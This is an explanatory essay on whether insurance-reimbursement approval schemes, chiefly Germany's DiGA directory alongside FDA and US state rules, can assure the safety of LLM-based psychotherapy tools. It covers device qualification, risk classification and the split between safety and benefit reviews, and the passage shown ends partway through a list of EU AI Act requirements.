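# Approving AI psychotherapy tools through reimbursement schemes for digital health apps

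## How digital therapeutics are approved and paid for

A digital therapeutic is software that itself delivers a treatment and carries a medical claim, such as relieving depression. Patients use it on a phone or computer, alone or with a clinician. Since 2020, German statutory health insurers have had to pay for any such product that the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) lists in its directory. A listed product is called a *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendung*, or DiGA. France, Austria and Belgium have followed with their own schemes. All four countries use reimbursement-linked approval, a public decision to have insurance pay for a health app if it meets set evidence conditions. Most of the therapy programmes approved so far present texts and exercises that people wrote in advance. Psychotherapy tools built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such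 as ChatGPT, generate their replies during the conversation. It is an open question whether schemes designed for the older products could assure the safety of these tools.

In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared reSET, an early American digital therapeutic. *Built to Run, but Stuck in First Gear?* (Brecher, Kraft and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first to treat substance use disorder with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT is a talking therapy that teaches patients to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep their disorder going. It uses set topics, worksheets and homework, so it is fairly easy to turn into software. Demand is also high. *DiGA-Report 2025* (Meskendahl and Bachmann), published by the German digital health industry association, puts the average wait for psychotherapy at 20 weeks from first contact.

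### Scripted programmes and generated replies

In a scripted CBT programme, the developers write every explanation, exercise and reply before the first patient logs in. The software shows a page, the patient answers a question or picks from a list, and a fixed rule determines which page comes next. Suppose a patient has quarrelled with a colleague and ticks "I always ruin everything" on a list of typical thoughts. The programme opens the lesson on overgeneralisation, as it does for every patient who ticks that line. An assessor can read all the lessons and follow all the branches. The assessor can also find out beforehand how the programme will respond, if at all, when a patient types into any free-text box that life is not worth living.

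An LLM therapy tool uses a large language model to generate its side of a therapy-like conversation. The tool is built on a foundation model, a general-purpose language model that another company usually supplies. The patient with the quarrel would describe it freely, and the model would compose a reply that nobody had written or read before. A second patient who begins with the same sentence may get a different reply, and the conversation may then take a different course. The FDA has discussed a hypothetical prescription device of this sort for adults with major depression who are not in therapy. Its outputs would be unique and would mimic a conversation with a human therapist.

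Makers can surround the LLM with other software. Limbic's telephone therapist, Unpacked, is the best-documented example on the US market. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes how it works. Software first screens what the patient has said and passes anyone at risk to a human. For other patients, it estimates their clinical state and assembles tightly limited instructions for the LLM, which drafts a reply. Further software checks that the draft is safe and follows the instructions before the patient hears it. Clinicians receive safety alerts in real time and can take over the treatment. The LLM still drafts what the patient hears, however, and Limbic can replace it with another.

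Some software uses AI without generating any text, for example a programme in which a trained classifier picks the next exercise from a fixed set. An assessor may therefore be able to read all the content of an "AI-based" app in advance, as with a scripted one, but cannot do so when the app generates its replies. The FDA has acknowledged that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026. Chatbots also differ psychologically from scripted apps. *Einsatz von KI in der ambulanten Psychotherapie* (Propp, 2026), a lawyer's talk published by the Berlin chamber of psychotherapists, quotes the view that chatbots fall in a grey zone between aid and agent, because simulating a therapeutic conversation creates a relationship that goes well beyond the use of a tool.

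### Four decisions behind the word "approval"

When a company announces that its health app has approval, it may be referring to any of four decisions made by different bodies.

| Decision | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | The maker itself for the lowest risk class; a notified body for higher classes | The FDA, where the product needs its review |
| Admission to insurance payment | BfArM, for all statutory insurers at once | Medicare, Medicaid programmes and private insurers, each for itself |
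| Price | The maker in the first year, then the maker and the insurers' national association | Each payer, by fee schedule or contract |
| Supervision afterwards | Notified bodies and state authorities for the device; BfArM for incident reports and for the listing | The FDA for the device; each payer for what it covers |

Permission to sell software depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker claims for it. Software with a medical purpose is a medical device and needs a CE mark in the European Union. The mark is the maker's declaration that the device meets the safety and performance requirements of EU law, which sorts devices into risk classes from I to III. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, a private organisation authorised to check medical devices, must examine the device before it carries the mark. BfArM has no say at this stage, and Brecher and colleagues point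 out that it therefore has less influence on the device market than the FDA.

The FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) describes three groups of mental health software: software that is not a device, software with low-risk functions that fall under enforcement discretion, meaning the agency has said it will not enforce certain legal requirements, and software that needs review before sale. The existing rules for digital therapeutics in the last group cover products without AI that patients use alongside their usual care. They require software validation, hazard analysis, labelling and well-controlled clinical trials.

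The two countries differ most on payment. In Germany, every statutory insurer must cover a listed app, whereas in the United States an app can have the FDA's permission and still have nobody to pay for it. Grace Chang, head of a company that screens voices for signs of depression and anxiety, told the advisory committee that start-ups face long regulatory cycles and unclear routes to reimbursement. She asked for the FDA and Medicare to coordinate their procedures.

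The decisions can also differ in Germany. An app with a CE mark can be sold to anyone willing to pay without being listed in the DiGA directory, and deletion from the directory does not withdraw the mark. By the end of 2025, sixteen DiGA had left the directory, including the mental health app MindDoc auf Rezept. Deletion ends insurers' duty to pay, which is a much weaker step than a safety recall. Supervision therefore falls under two sets of rules. Device law requires makers to report serious incidents with any device. The DiGA rules require makers of listed apps to notify BfArM of significant changes and, since July 2026, require makers of permanently listed apps to collect data on use and health.

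### The DiGA process in outline

A device must have its CE mark before its maker applies to BfArM. BfArM's *What is a Digital Health Application (DiGA)?* lists the other conditions. The device must achieve its medical purpose mainly through its digital function, it must support the detection, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease (or the corresponding care of injuries and disabilities), and the patient must be among its users. At first, only devices up to class IIa were eligible. A 2024 law added class IIb, but devices in that class can obtain only a permanent listing.

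The maker applies through an electronic portal for either a permanent listing, which requires complete proof of benefit, or a provisional one, which allows paid use for a limited time while the maker gathers that proof. BfArM then has three months to decide. It checks the maker's statements about matters such as data protection, interoperability and user-friendliness, and it examines the evidence for a positive care effect, which is either a medical benefit or a patient-relevant improvement in how care is organised.

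About a third of completed applications have led to a listing. By 3 December 2025 BfArM had received 240 applications, 186 of them for provisional listing. Makers withdrew 127, BfArM refused 28, and 12 were still pending. The other 73 led to a listing, though 16 of those apps had since left the directory. Withdrawals outnumbered refusals, probably because many makers learn during the assessment that BfArM will refuse their application.

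Once an app is listed, a doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe it to any of about 73 million insured people, typically for 90 days, and the patient's insurer issues a code that activates it. Patients can also apply directly to their insurer with evidence of a diagnosis, which happens in around one case in ten. Meskendahl and Bachmann estimate that patients had redeemed about 1.6 million codes by the end of 2025, about 690,000 of them in that year.

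Patients can get a DiGA directly from their insurer, which is hard to reconcile with the legal definition. Because the statute describes a DiGA as *supporting* treatment, Propp concludes that it may accompany psychotherapy but never replace it. Yet a patient who gets an app from the insurer while waiting for a therapist has no psychotherapy for it to support, and Propp doesn't say what the app is supporting in that case. The question would be more pressing for a tool that talks like a therapist.

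In the first year, insurers pay the price the maker sets. Caps on this price apply from the 2,001st prescription, but the framework agreement exempts AI-based products from them. From the thirteenth month, insurers pay a price that the maker negotiates with the GKV-Spitzenverband, the national association of statutory health insurers. Brecher and colleagues report that makers' own prices per 90 days range from 119 to 952 euros, with an average of nearly 500 euros in 2024, and that negotiated prices average 266 euros. Insurers pay the same flat rate whether a patient recovers, gets worse or stops after a day, although the 2024 law also provides for a performance-based component.

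### Where things stand in December 2026

The directory held 62 DiGA in early October 2026, 50 of them permanently listed, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), an item on a German press-release site that cites BfArM. Thirty were in the psyche category, the same number as at the end of 2025. This category covers more than psychotherapy for depression and anxiety. Meskendahl and Bachmann's list for 2025 includes two programmes for quitting smoking, a course for chronic pain and a training course for parents of children with ADHD.

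In a May 2026 talk, Propp counted only two AI-based products among the 30 apps, and those two may not use generative AI. Propp listed chatbots that generate their replies and learn from treatment results as a current research topic. No DiGA appears to conduct therapy with a generative model, but European device law does not rule out such models. In 2025, according to Propp, Prof. Valmed became the first LLM approved as a medical device. It helps doctors and psychotherapists with clinical decisions, and they can check its answers before acting on them.

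At the latest check, the US FDA had authorised no generative AI device for mental health. The director of its device centre told the advisory committee this in November 2025, when the agency's list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,200 entries. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status page kept by an app vendor, checked the list on 29 September 2026 and found no such device among its 1,614 authorisations. The list alone is weak evidence, since the FDA compiles it mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and says that it is not comprehensive. But a government spokesperson also told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device for any purpose. The nearest case may be UpDoc, a product with a voice agent, which the FDA cleared in 2025, but Innolitics describes the role of its voice AI as limited.

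Most of the digital mental health products that the FDA authorises use older technology. A November 2025 legal commentary on Mondaq says that few such products are authorised, and that most are prescription-only, supplement clinical care and do not use AI. In July 2026 the agency cleared Motivista, another digital therapeutic that does not converse, for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. Unpacked is in use without authorisation under TEMPO, an FDA pilot that lets selected digital devices reach Medicare patients while their makers report real-world data. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative devices in August and took comments until 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in November the agency was still planning its policy on these devices and had hundreds of comments to consider.

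### The argument for including LLM therapy tools

People are already using LLMs for mental health without waiting for regulators. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the FDA's committee about a study in which nearly a quarter of LLM users reported doing so. Most developers have reason to stay out of the regulated area. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Insurance payment could give developers a reason to enter it, because to get paid they have to claim a medical purpose, submit evidence and accept supervision. Patients and clinicians also get a public list that separates examined tools from the rest.

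The conclusion that such a scheme could assure the safety of LLM therapy tools needs five premises:

1. The scheme reaches the tools people use. A patient who confides in a general-purpose chatbot gains nothing from the scrutiny of a listed one.
2. The entry test covers the harms these tools can cause. FDA staff have named missed crises, misread symptoms and inadequate therapeutic content among the hazards.
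3. The trials and provisional periods yield valid evidence, so that a good result reflects what the tool does for patients.
4. Monitoring after listing detects harm, including harm to people who stop using the tool and send no more data.
5. The approved product stays the product in use, even when its maker or the supplier of the foundation model changes something.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false, though the scheme might still do some good. Even a flawless trial offers little protection if the tool behaves differently a year later, and closely monitoring listed products doesn't detect what happens on unlisted ones. The following sections examine the premises in this order.

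## Which therapy chatbots the rules reach

Only a medical device can become a DiGA, so the first premise depends on which chatbots are medical devices. In the European Union and the United States, whether a chatbot is one depends mainly on what its maker claims it is for. Two chatbots built on the same foundation model may therefore give an unhappy user similar replies even if only one is a medical device.

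### Intended purpose

The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. The intended purpose is the use that the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in the clinical evaluation. A manufacturer that promises on social media to relieve depression has probably given its app a medical purpose, even if the terms of use describe the app as a companion.

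Software doesn't become a medical device just because it could cause harm. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which EU member states agree on how to apply the MDR, says so explicitly in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised 2025). A chatbot could seriously harm a suicidal user and still fall outside the MDR because its maker never claimed a medical purpose. Risk matters only after software qualifies as a device, when its maker has to determine its class.

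The software must also do more than store, transmit or look up information. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), applies this condition to mental health products in *Digital Mental Health Technology*. A course of ten fixed lessons that the user picks from a menu has low functionality, like a digital book, and is not a device even if it has a medical purpose. Any function that uses AI to process what the user enters has high functionality, and the MHRA's examples include a generative chatbot that only collects a new user's name and symptoms at sign-in. An LLM therapy tool will always meet this condition, so whether it is a device depends on its purpose.

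US law similarly defines a device as a product intended for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. "Intended use" means the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) explains that the agency can infer this intent from what a firm says, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. On paper, this gives the FDA more discretion than the EU definition gives regulators. The FDA could argue that an app that takes users through a structured course of CBT for panic attacks is intended to treat panic disorder, even if the firm never uses the word "treat".

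MHRA also considers how people use a product. In one of its examples, a maker's website promises only better well-being, but doctors in primary care regularly recommend the app to people with moderate depression. MHRA says the maker must either have the app regulated as a medical device or remove every suggestion of a medical use and make sure that nobody recommends it for one. This approach would catch some products that a check of the label alone would miss. However, the regulator still needs some sign of medical use that it can hold against the maker, and private conversations between a user and a chatbot rarely provide one.

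### Treatment claims and wellness claims

In 2016 the US Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if its purpose is to support healthy living and it has nothing to do with diagnosing, preventing, easing, treating or curing any illness. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), reissued on 6 January, interprets this exclusion and adds a policy of leaving other low-risk wellness products alone.

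The FDA accepts two kinds of wellness claim. The first concerns general health, such as promoting relaxation, managing stress or improving sleep, and mentions no disease. The second may mention a chronic disease, but only to claim that a healthy lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it, and only where that link is well accepted. The FDA's mental health example is software that records sleep, work and exercise, which as part of a healthy lifestyle may help people live well with anxiety. A claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder" is not a wellness claim. The guidance contains no example of a product that holds conversations.

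The January revision did little to fill this gap. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the agency kept its two-part test and mainly extended the policy to wearables that estimate values such as blood pressure. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), by another law firm, warns of new ambiguities, one of which could affect chatbots. The guidance's passage on wearables ends with a list of disqualifying features, the first of which is any reference to a specific disease in a product's labelling, advertising, user interface or functionality. The FDA presumably means the list for products with sensors, because applying it to all products would rule out the guidance's own anxiety example a page earlier. If the list did apply to chatbots, an app that discussed a user's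 depression by name would lose its wellness status.

To pass the second part of the FDA's test, a product must be low risk. It fails if it uses a technology that may endanger users unless specific regulatory controls apply. The FDA also advises makers to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type, and it has a regulation for computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders. A chatbot that conducts CBT-like sessions presented as stress management might therefore fail on risk even though its claims are acceptable.

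But the risk test is part of the FDA's enforcement policy, while the statute excludes lifestyle software regardless of risk. If a chatbot is truly intended only to help with stress and is unrelated to any disease, it isn't a device, and the FDA can't enforce device requirements against it. To regulate it, the agency would have to show that its real intended use is medical, which would again depend on the maker's claims and the product's design.

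The FDA counts tens of thousands of apps that monitor or support mental health, and says most of those on sale are consumer wellness apps it has not reviewed. By November 2025 it had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices. It also warns that being covered by its wellness policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

### Class IIa or class IIb

In the EU, a medical device's class determines how much outside scrutiny it gets. Rule 11 of the MDR sets the class of most software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in a person's health (class IIb) or death or irreversible deterioration (class III). All other medical software is in class I, which makers certify themselves.

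MDCG takes the MDR's phrase about information and decisions to describe how medical software in general works. It therefore rejects the argument that a therapy chatbot belongs in class I because it gives the treatment itself and does not inform anyone's decision about treatment. MHRA concludes that almost all mental health software that qualifies as a device will be at least class IIa under the MDR.

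MDCG offers an indicative table, adapted from an international framework, for choosing between the higher classes. The table combines the seriousness of the patient's situation with the role of the software's output.

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
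| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A maker has some good arguments for class IIa. MDCG places cognitive therapy software in that class when a specialist decides on the necessary therapy from the software's results, and a tool used under a psychotherapist's supervision resembles this example. The maker can also limit the intended purpose to mild complaints, exclude people at risk of suicide and refer them to a human, then argue that a poor reply is unlikely to cause serious deterioration. In addition, BfArM listed programmes for depression while class IIb devices were still ineligible, so those programmes must have been in class IIa or lower. Some of them entered the market under the older EU directive, however, which weakens them as precedents. Software of this kind was typically in class I then, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2021-24 Examples for Software Classification of Software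 as a Medical Device*, a consultancy's commentary on earlier EU guidance.

The argument for class IIb uses the same table. MDCG treats depression as a serious condition, and a chatbot that conducts therapy by itself is providing treatment, which in a serious situation puts it in class IIb. MDCG also puts software that only scores depression from a patient's reported symptoms in class IIb. It would be odd for a questionnaire to be in a higher class than a chatbot that talks to the same patient every day and has to detect when the depression gets worse. When more than one rule or sub-rule applies, the MDR requires the strictest.

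The guidance isn't entirely consistent on these examples. OpenRegulatory asks why the cognitive therapy software is in class IIa and the depression score in class IIb, when both could miss a patient who becomes suicidal, and why a missed suicide risk would not lead to class III. The revision is still inconsistent. In the Estonian edition of the final text, MDCG (2025) keeps the depression score in class IIb but assigns it to an international risk category that the table equates with class IIa. A manufacturer and a notified body could therefore both cite the guidance and disagree about the class.

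Rule 22 also makes Class III a real possibility. It puts a therapeutic device in that class if the device has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it manages the patient. MDCG's example is cognitive therapy software that adapts its treatment of depression to its own diagnostic feedback. Many designs for LLM therapy tools come close to this, since they estimate the patient's state and choose the next intervention accordingly. A maker could argue that responding to what a patient has just said is conversation, not diagnosis. This is plausible for a tool that keeps to one exercise, but much less so for one that calculates a symptom score each week and changes the treatment plan when the score rises.

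Class IIb is better supported than IIa for a tool that treats depression without a clinician deciding on the therapy. Class IIa fits a tool whose results a specialist reviews before choosing the treatment, or one for a condition that is not serious. A tool that both assesses and treats could fall into class III.

### What the class means for a DiGA

A tool's medical device class determines how it can enter the German scheme. Provisional listing is open to class IIa tools but not to class IIb tools, so the maker of a class IIb tool must finish the trial before insurers pay for anyone to use it. A class III tool cannot become a DiGA.

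This arrangement protects patients, because the riskier tools reach them through the scheme only after the maker has proved a benefit. It also gives makers a strong reason to aim for class IIa, since most applicants choose the provisional route. They can do this by changing the product, for instance by adding a therapist who reviews each assessment, or by changing how they describe it. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the European trade association for medical imaging and health IT, notes that makers can still describe their software as informing clinical management rather than driving it. Notified bodies have to check such descriptions against the product and may reach different results. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reports that differing decisions on qualification and classification across member states have created legal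 uncertainty.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would change Rule 11. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) lists software among the products the Commission wants to move to lower classes, and notes that devices moving down can avoid assessment by a notified body. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, explains that the complaint behind the change is that virtually no medical software is in class I under the current rule.

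The proposed text would probably not move LLM therapy tools for depression out of classes IIa and IIb. It makes class I the starting point, but software for a serious situation goes into class IIb if there is a risk of serious deterioration, and into class IIa if it drives or informs clinical management. Even software for a non-serious situation goes into class IIa. COCIR concludes that hardly anything would remain in class I. It also complains that "risk of causing" is unclear, because the risk could come from the software's output, the disease or the wider situation. If the risk comes from the disease, every depression tool belongs in class IIb, but if it comes from the output, a maker can argue that its safeguards keep the tool in class IIa.

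COCIR would instead make the class depend on professional oversight. In a serious situation, software would be in class IIa if a health professional oversees its output and in class IIb if not. This would settle most of the argument about therapy tools, and oversight is easier to check than the difference between informing and driving. But COCIR would also put software for non-serious conditions in class I even without oversight. A maker could then certify its own chatbot for mild complaints and put it on the market, although mild complaints can get worse during treatment.

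### Four products

How far the rules reach is easier to see from four kinds of product that a person with depression might encounter.

The most common therapy chatbot is probably a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Its maker offers it for tasks such as writing, programming and search, so it has no medical purpose under the MDR, even when someone uses it for therapy. The FDA likewise notes that foundation models may not themselves be medical devices. The assistant would have a medical purpose if its maker advertised it as help for depression. If the maker instead added a separate therapy module, only that module would be a device under MDCG's approach, but the maker would have to assess how the surrounding interface affected it.

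Surveys suggest that this use is widespread. McBain and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2025 that 13 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21, and 22 percent of those aged 18 to 21, had used generative AI for mental health advice. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a third of British respondents had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center reported that 12 percent of American teenagers had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice. These figures are not directly comparable, because they cover uses as different as asking how to sleep before an exam and confiding in a chatbot every night. In 2025, patients redeemed fewer than one DiGA code for every hundred people insured, across all conditions.

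Ash, from the US start-up Slingshot AI, is harder to classify. The company launched it in July 2025 as an AI designed for therapy but treats it as a wellness product. It talks to users as a therapist would and is not a general assistant that people happen to use for support. Under US law, much depends on whether "therapy" implies a disease. Many people without a disorder see a therapist about grief or a failing relationship, so Slingshot can argue that Ash is for them. The FDA could point to the word "therapy", the product's design and the agency's existing regulation of behavioural therapy software. Neither argument clearly settles the question. *Paranoid Android*, a review by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory of the 116 public comments sent to the FDA's advisory committee, reports that clinicians' groups asked the agency to define "therapy" for this field.

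MHRA's criteria would be harder for such an app to avoid. The agency lists "AI therapist" among the clinical tasks that count as treatment. It also considers whether the product is for people whose symptoms are severe enough for a diagnosis. If an app includes a standard depression questionnaire and lets people continue whatever their score, MHRA infers that the app is for people with symptoms that severe. A wellness app could stay outside the rules by turning away people with high scores, but it would then need somewhere to send them.

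A prescribed CBT tool is the easiest case because its maker claims that it treats a named disorder, which makes it a device in both the EU and the United States. The FDA's existing category for computerised behavioural therapy is limited to use under a prescriber's supervision for a specific diagnosis. A generative tool could fit this category poorly, because patients will bring it problems outside the diagnosis. The FDA has noted that the evidence a chatbot therapist needs depends on whether it is for one condition or several. A prescribed CBT tool is the kind of product that could become a DiGA in Germany, by a route that depends on its device class.

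Software that supports a human therapist may or may not count as a medical device. A program that only books appointments is administrative and has no medical purpose. MHRA also treats a messaging function as low in functionality if it only carries a patient's text to a human coach, who answers it. If the software ranks patients by risk and the coach does not check every result, the function becomes a device. Software that uses an LLM to draft therapeutic replies for the therapist to approve would also be a device. There is a good case for placing such a tool in class IIa, because a specialist makes the decisions. But if only the therapist sees the tool, it cannot become a DiGA, however much it affects patients' care.

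### Can a payment scheme reach the rest?

Reimbursement rules bind only firms that want reimbursement. A company that sells subscriptions, or gives its chatbot away to attract users, can ignore the conditions set by BfArM and Medicare without losing anything it now has. Stricter conditions might make this worse. If an LLM therapy tool in class IIb needs a completed trial before it can be reimbursed, some makers will drop the medical claim and sell much the same conversation as a wellness product. The scheme would then assure the safety of a small group of products while people kept using others outside it.

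Supporters can reply that prescribers and payers influence demand. A listed tool costs the patient little or nothing, and a doctor has usually recommended it. This should matter most to people who already see a doctor. It matters less to a teenager who has no diagnosis or does not want one on record. General assistants are also available immediately, without the steps needed to get a DiGA. Payment can probably move some patients from unexamined tools to examined ones, but it gives no control over people who keep using the unexamined ones.

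US states have begun to write other laws that could cover these chatbots. Dworkin (2025), a lawyer at Covington, lists Illinois, Utah and Nevada among the states that have restricted mental health chatbots or set conditions for them. The laws have different triggers, which largely determine the products each law can cover.

Illinois adopted the strictest rule in August 2025, allowing only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative and supplementary work, but not to make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. On its face, the law would bar an autonomous tool even if it had good trial results, because the law restricts who provides therapy. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash saw a message urging them to write to their legislators.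 In it, Ash's maker, Slingshot, complained that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Slingshot has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has some force because general assistants that don't offer therapy remained available.

Nevada's 2025 law prohibits AI providers from representing that their systems can provide mental or behavioural health care. Like device law, it therefore depends on the maker's claims, and a general assistant can comply by not making such claims. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts the sale and sharing of what users tell them. Its broader definition includes a chatbot that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, even if the supplier never says so. This would make it difficult for suppliers to avoid Utah's requirements by labelling an app that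 behaves like a therapist as a wellness product.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, applies to systems that can sustain a human-like relationship over many conversations. Their operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. Because the law depends on what a system can do, a maker cannot avoid this duty by leaving out medical claims. The law therefore comes closest to covering the general assistants that people confide in, though how many of them fit the definition is debatable.

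State law also has limits. Clinicians' groups told the FDA that they wanted uniform federal protection instead of a patchwork of state rules, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order for a national AI policy that is aimed at state laws. Arnall Golden Gregory notes that such an order cannot by itself create regulations. Even where the state laws stand, they impose duties to disclose, to refer people in crisis or to keep away from therapy altogether, and none of these four laws requires the maker of an unlisted chatbot to prove that talking to it helps.

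## Safety and benefit as separate tests

The second premise requires the entry test to cover the harms an LLM therapy tool can cause. Whether it does depends on who does the testing. In Germany, a notified body reviews the tool's safety, and BfArM later judges its benefit, normally without looking at safety again. If the notified body overlooks a harm, BfArM may well list the app anyway.

### What BfArM takes as proved

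The division comes from the German health ministry's ordinance on DiGA, the *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (DiGAV, 2020). Under section 3, the CE mark generally counts as proof that an app is safe and works properly. BfArM may make further checks only for good reason, and can then ask the maker for documents such as the certificates from the CE procedure. The ordinance doesn't define a good reason. A patient's death would surely qualify, but the use of a generative model alone may not, because BfArM would then be re-examining a whole category of products that it is supposed to presume safe.

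BfArM examines data protection, data security, quality and the positive care effect. To prove a positive care effect, the maker can show a medical benefit, such as a shorter illness, or an improvement in one of nine aspects of care, including access, adherence to treatment and patient safety. A maker could therefore choose to prove that its app improves patient safety, but it doesn't have to. However, makers of class IIb apps must prove a medical benefit, as Gladkov (2026) points out in *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) & digitale Pflegeanwendungen (DiPA)*, a presentation for the medical technology association BVMed.

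A tool could benefit most patients and still be dangerous for a few, and proving the benefit does little to rule out these rare harms. Suppose 10,000 patients use a tool and 20 of them get worse by ten points on a depression scale. Those 20 change the average by 0.02 points, which is too small for any trial to detect.

Two of the quality requirements do concern safety. An app's medical content must match the generally recognised state of medical knowledge, and the app must include measures to protect patients. The maker confirms both by ticking statements in a questionnaire. The statements on patient safety include that the app:

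- makes clear who should not use it;
- warns users of risks in context;
- refers them to a doctor when measurements or results are critical;
- recommends stopping or changing use when it detects a defined condition.

The maker of an LLM therapy tool could truthfully tick all of these statements even if the tool missed one suicidal patient in ten, because none of them concerns how often the app detects the condition. The questionnaire also requires consistency checks on the values users enter, which make sense for a blood sugar reading but not for a sentence about wanting to disappear.

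A separate questionnaire on data security comes closer to covering the foundation model. The maker must state whether it keeps a full list of third-party software products, monitors new risks those products pose to patient safety, and can block the app and notify users if necessary. A foundation model from another company would plausibly count as a third-party product. Here too, BfArM receives the maker's own statement and no test results.

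BfArM also gets free access to the app, so its staff could hold test conversations with a chatbot. The ordinance doesn't require them to, and a few dozen conversations would probably not reveal a failure that affects one user in 500.

There are good reasons for this arrangement. In a position paper on the law that created the scheme, BVMed quotes the reasoning that BfArM should check only what CE certification has not already covered. A second safety review would take time and money, and the notified body has already seen the technical file. If a German agency rejected lawfully CE-marked devices as unsafe, it would also conflict with the EU's single market.

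But the arrangement makes it easy to overstate what a listing means. The joint press release *Neue DiGA-Verordnung sorgt für mehr Bürokratie statt für bessere Versorgung* (2026), from the pharmaceutical association vfa and other industry groups, describes DiGA as already checked and continuously monitored, with safety first among the things checked. That fairly describes the CE procedure and the DiGA scheme together, but it doesn't mean that BfArM has tested the safety of each listed app.

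In the United States, by contrast, the FDA considers safety and effectiveness together when it reviews a new device, and weighs the benefits against the risks. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted the statistical analysis of therapy chatbot trials to account for adverse events and false negatives, such as missed crises. A German maker may include such data in its application to BfArM, but BfArM's test of benefit doesn't depend on them.

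### What happens before the CE mark

The MDR's requirements for digital devices include clinical evaluation, safety reporting, IT security and technical documentation, according to *Der Cyber Resilience Act und Medizinprodukte* (2026), an article by the law firm reuschlaw. For a therapy tool, the maker's risk management is probably the most important work.

The MDR defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The maker lists the hazards it can foresee, estimates the probability and severity of harm from each, reduces the risks as far as possible and decides whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. One hazard, with the highest possible severity, is that the tool fails to recognise a suicidal patient. The probability of harm depends on how many patients disclose suicidal thoughts, how many of those disclosures the tool misses, and how often a missed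 disclosure leads to injury or death. Clinical studies give a rough disclosure rate, and the maker can measure the miss rate in tests. Hardly any data show how often a miss leads to harm, so the maker has to rely on judgement.

The miss rate is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on which sample of possible conversations developers test. A tool may catch nearly every patient who writes "I want to kill myself" but far fewer who write that their family would be better off without them. If most of the test messages are explicit, the measured miss rate will be too low.

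Makers must reduce risks first through safer design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings. Limbic's risk screening is a protective measure. A statement in the instructions that the tool is unsuitable for emergencies is only a warning, and a patient in crisis is unlikely to look it up.

In the clinical evaluation, the maker collects evidence that the device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Except for class III devices and implants, the MDR doesn't generally require a new clinical study. The maker can use published data on an equivalent device if the two are technically similar, including in their software algorithms. The many trials of scripted CBT programmes should therefore carry little weight for a tool that generates its replies.

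The maker puts the design, risk analysis, test results and clinical evaluation into a technical file. For classes IIa and IIb, the notified body audits the maker's quality management system and reads the technical files of representative products. If a start-up has only one product, the notified body will probably read its file. The notified body may demand more tests, and it repeats the audit at least once a year. But the MDR sets no minimum detection rate for suicidal crises and no standard set of test conversations, so one notified body might accept a tool that another would not. Outside researchers can't compare the notified bodies' decisions because the files are confidential.

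The order of the two reviews creates a further problem. The notified body accepts the remaining risks because of the expected benefit, often before the maker has finished the comparative study that BfArM requires. If the study then shows only a small benefit, some of those risks may no longer be justified. Under the MDR, the maker must update its clinical evaluation, but BfArM doesn't reopen the safety question when it decides on a permanent listing.

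### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will add requirements that suit LLM therapy tools better than some of the general device rules do. An AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which covers any LLM therapy tool in class IIa or above. The maker will have to:

- manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health;
- check its data for bias;
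- keep automatic logs;
- allow for human oversight;
- state the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use.

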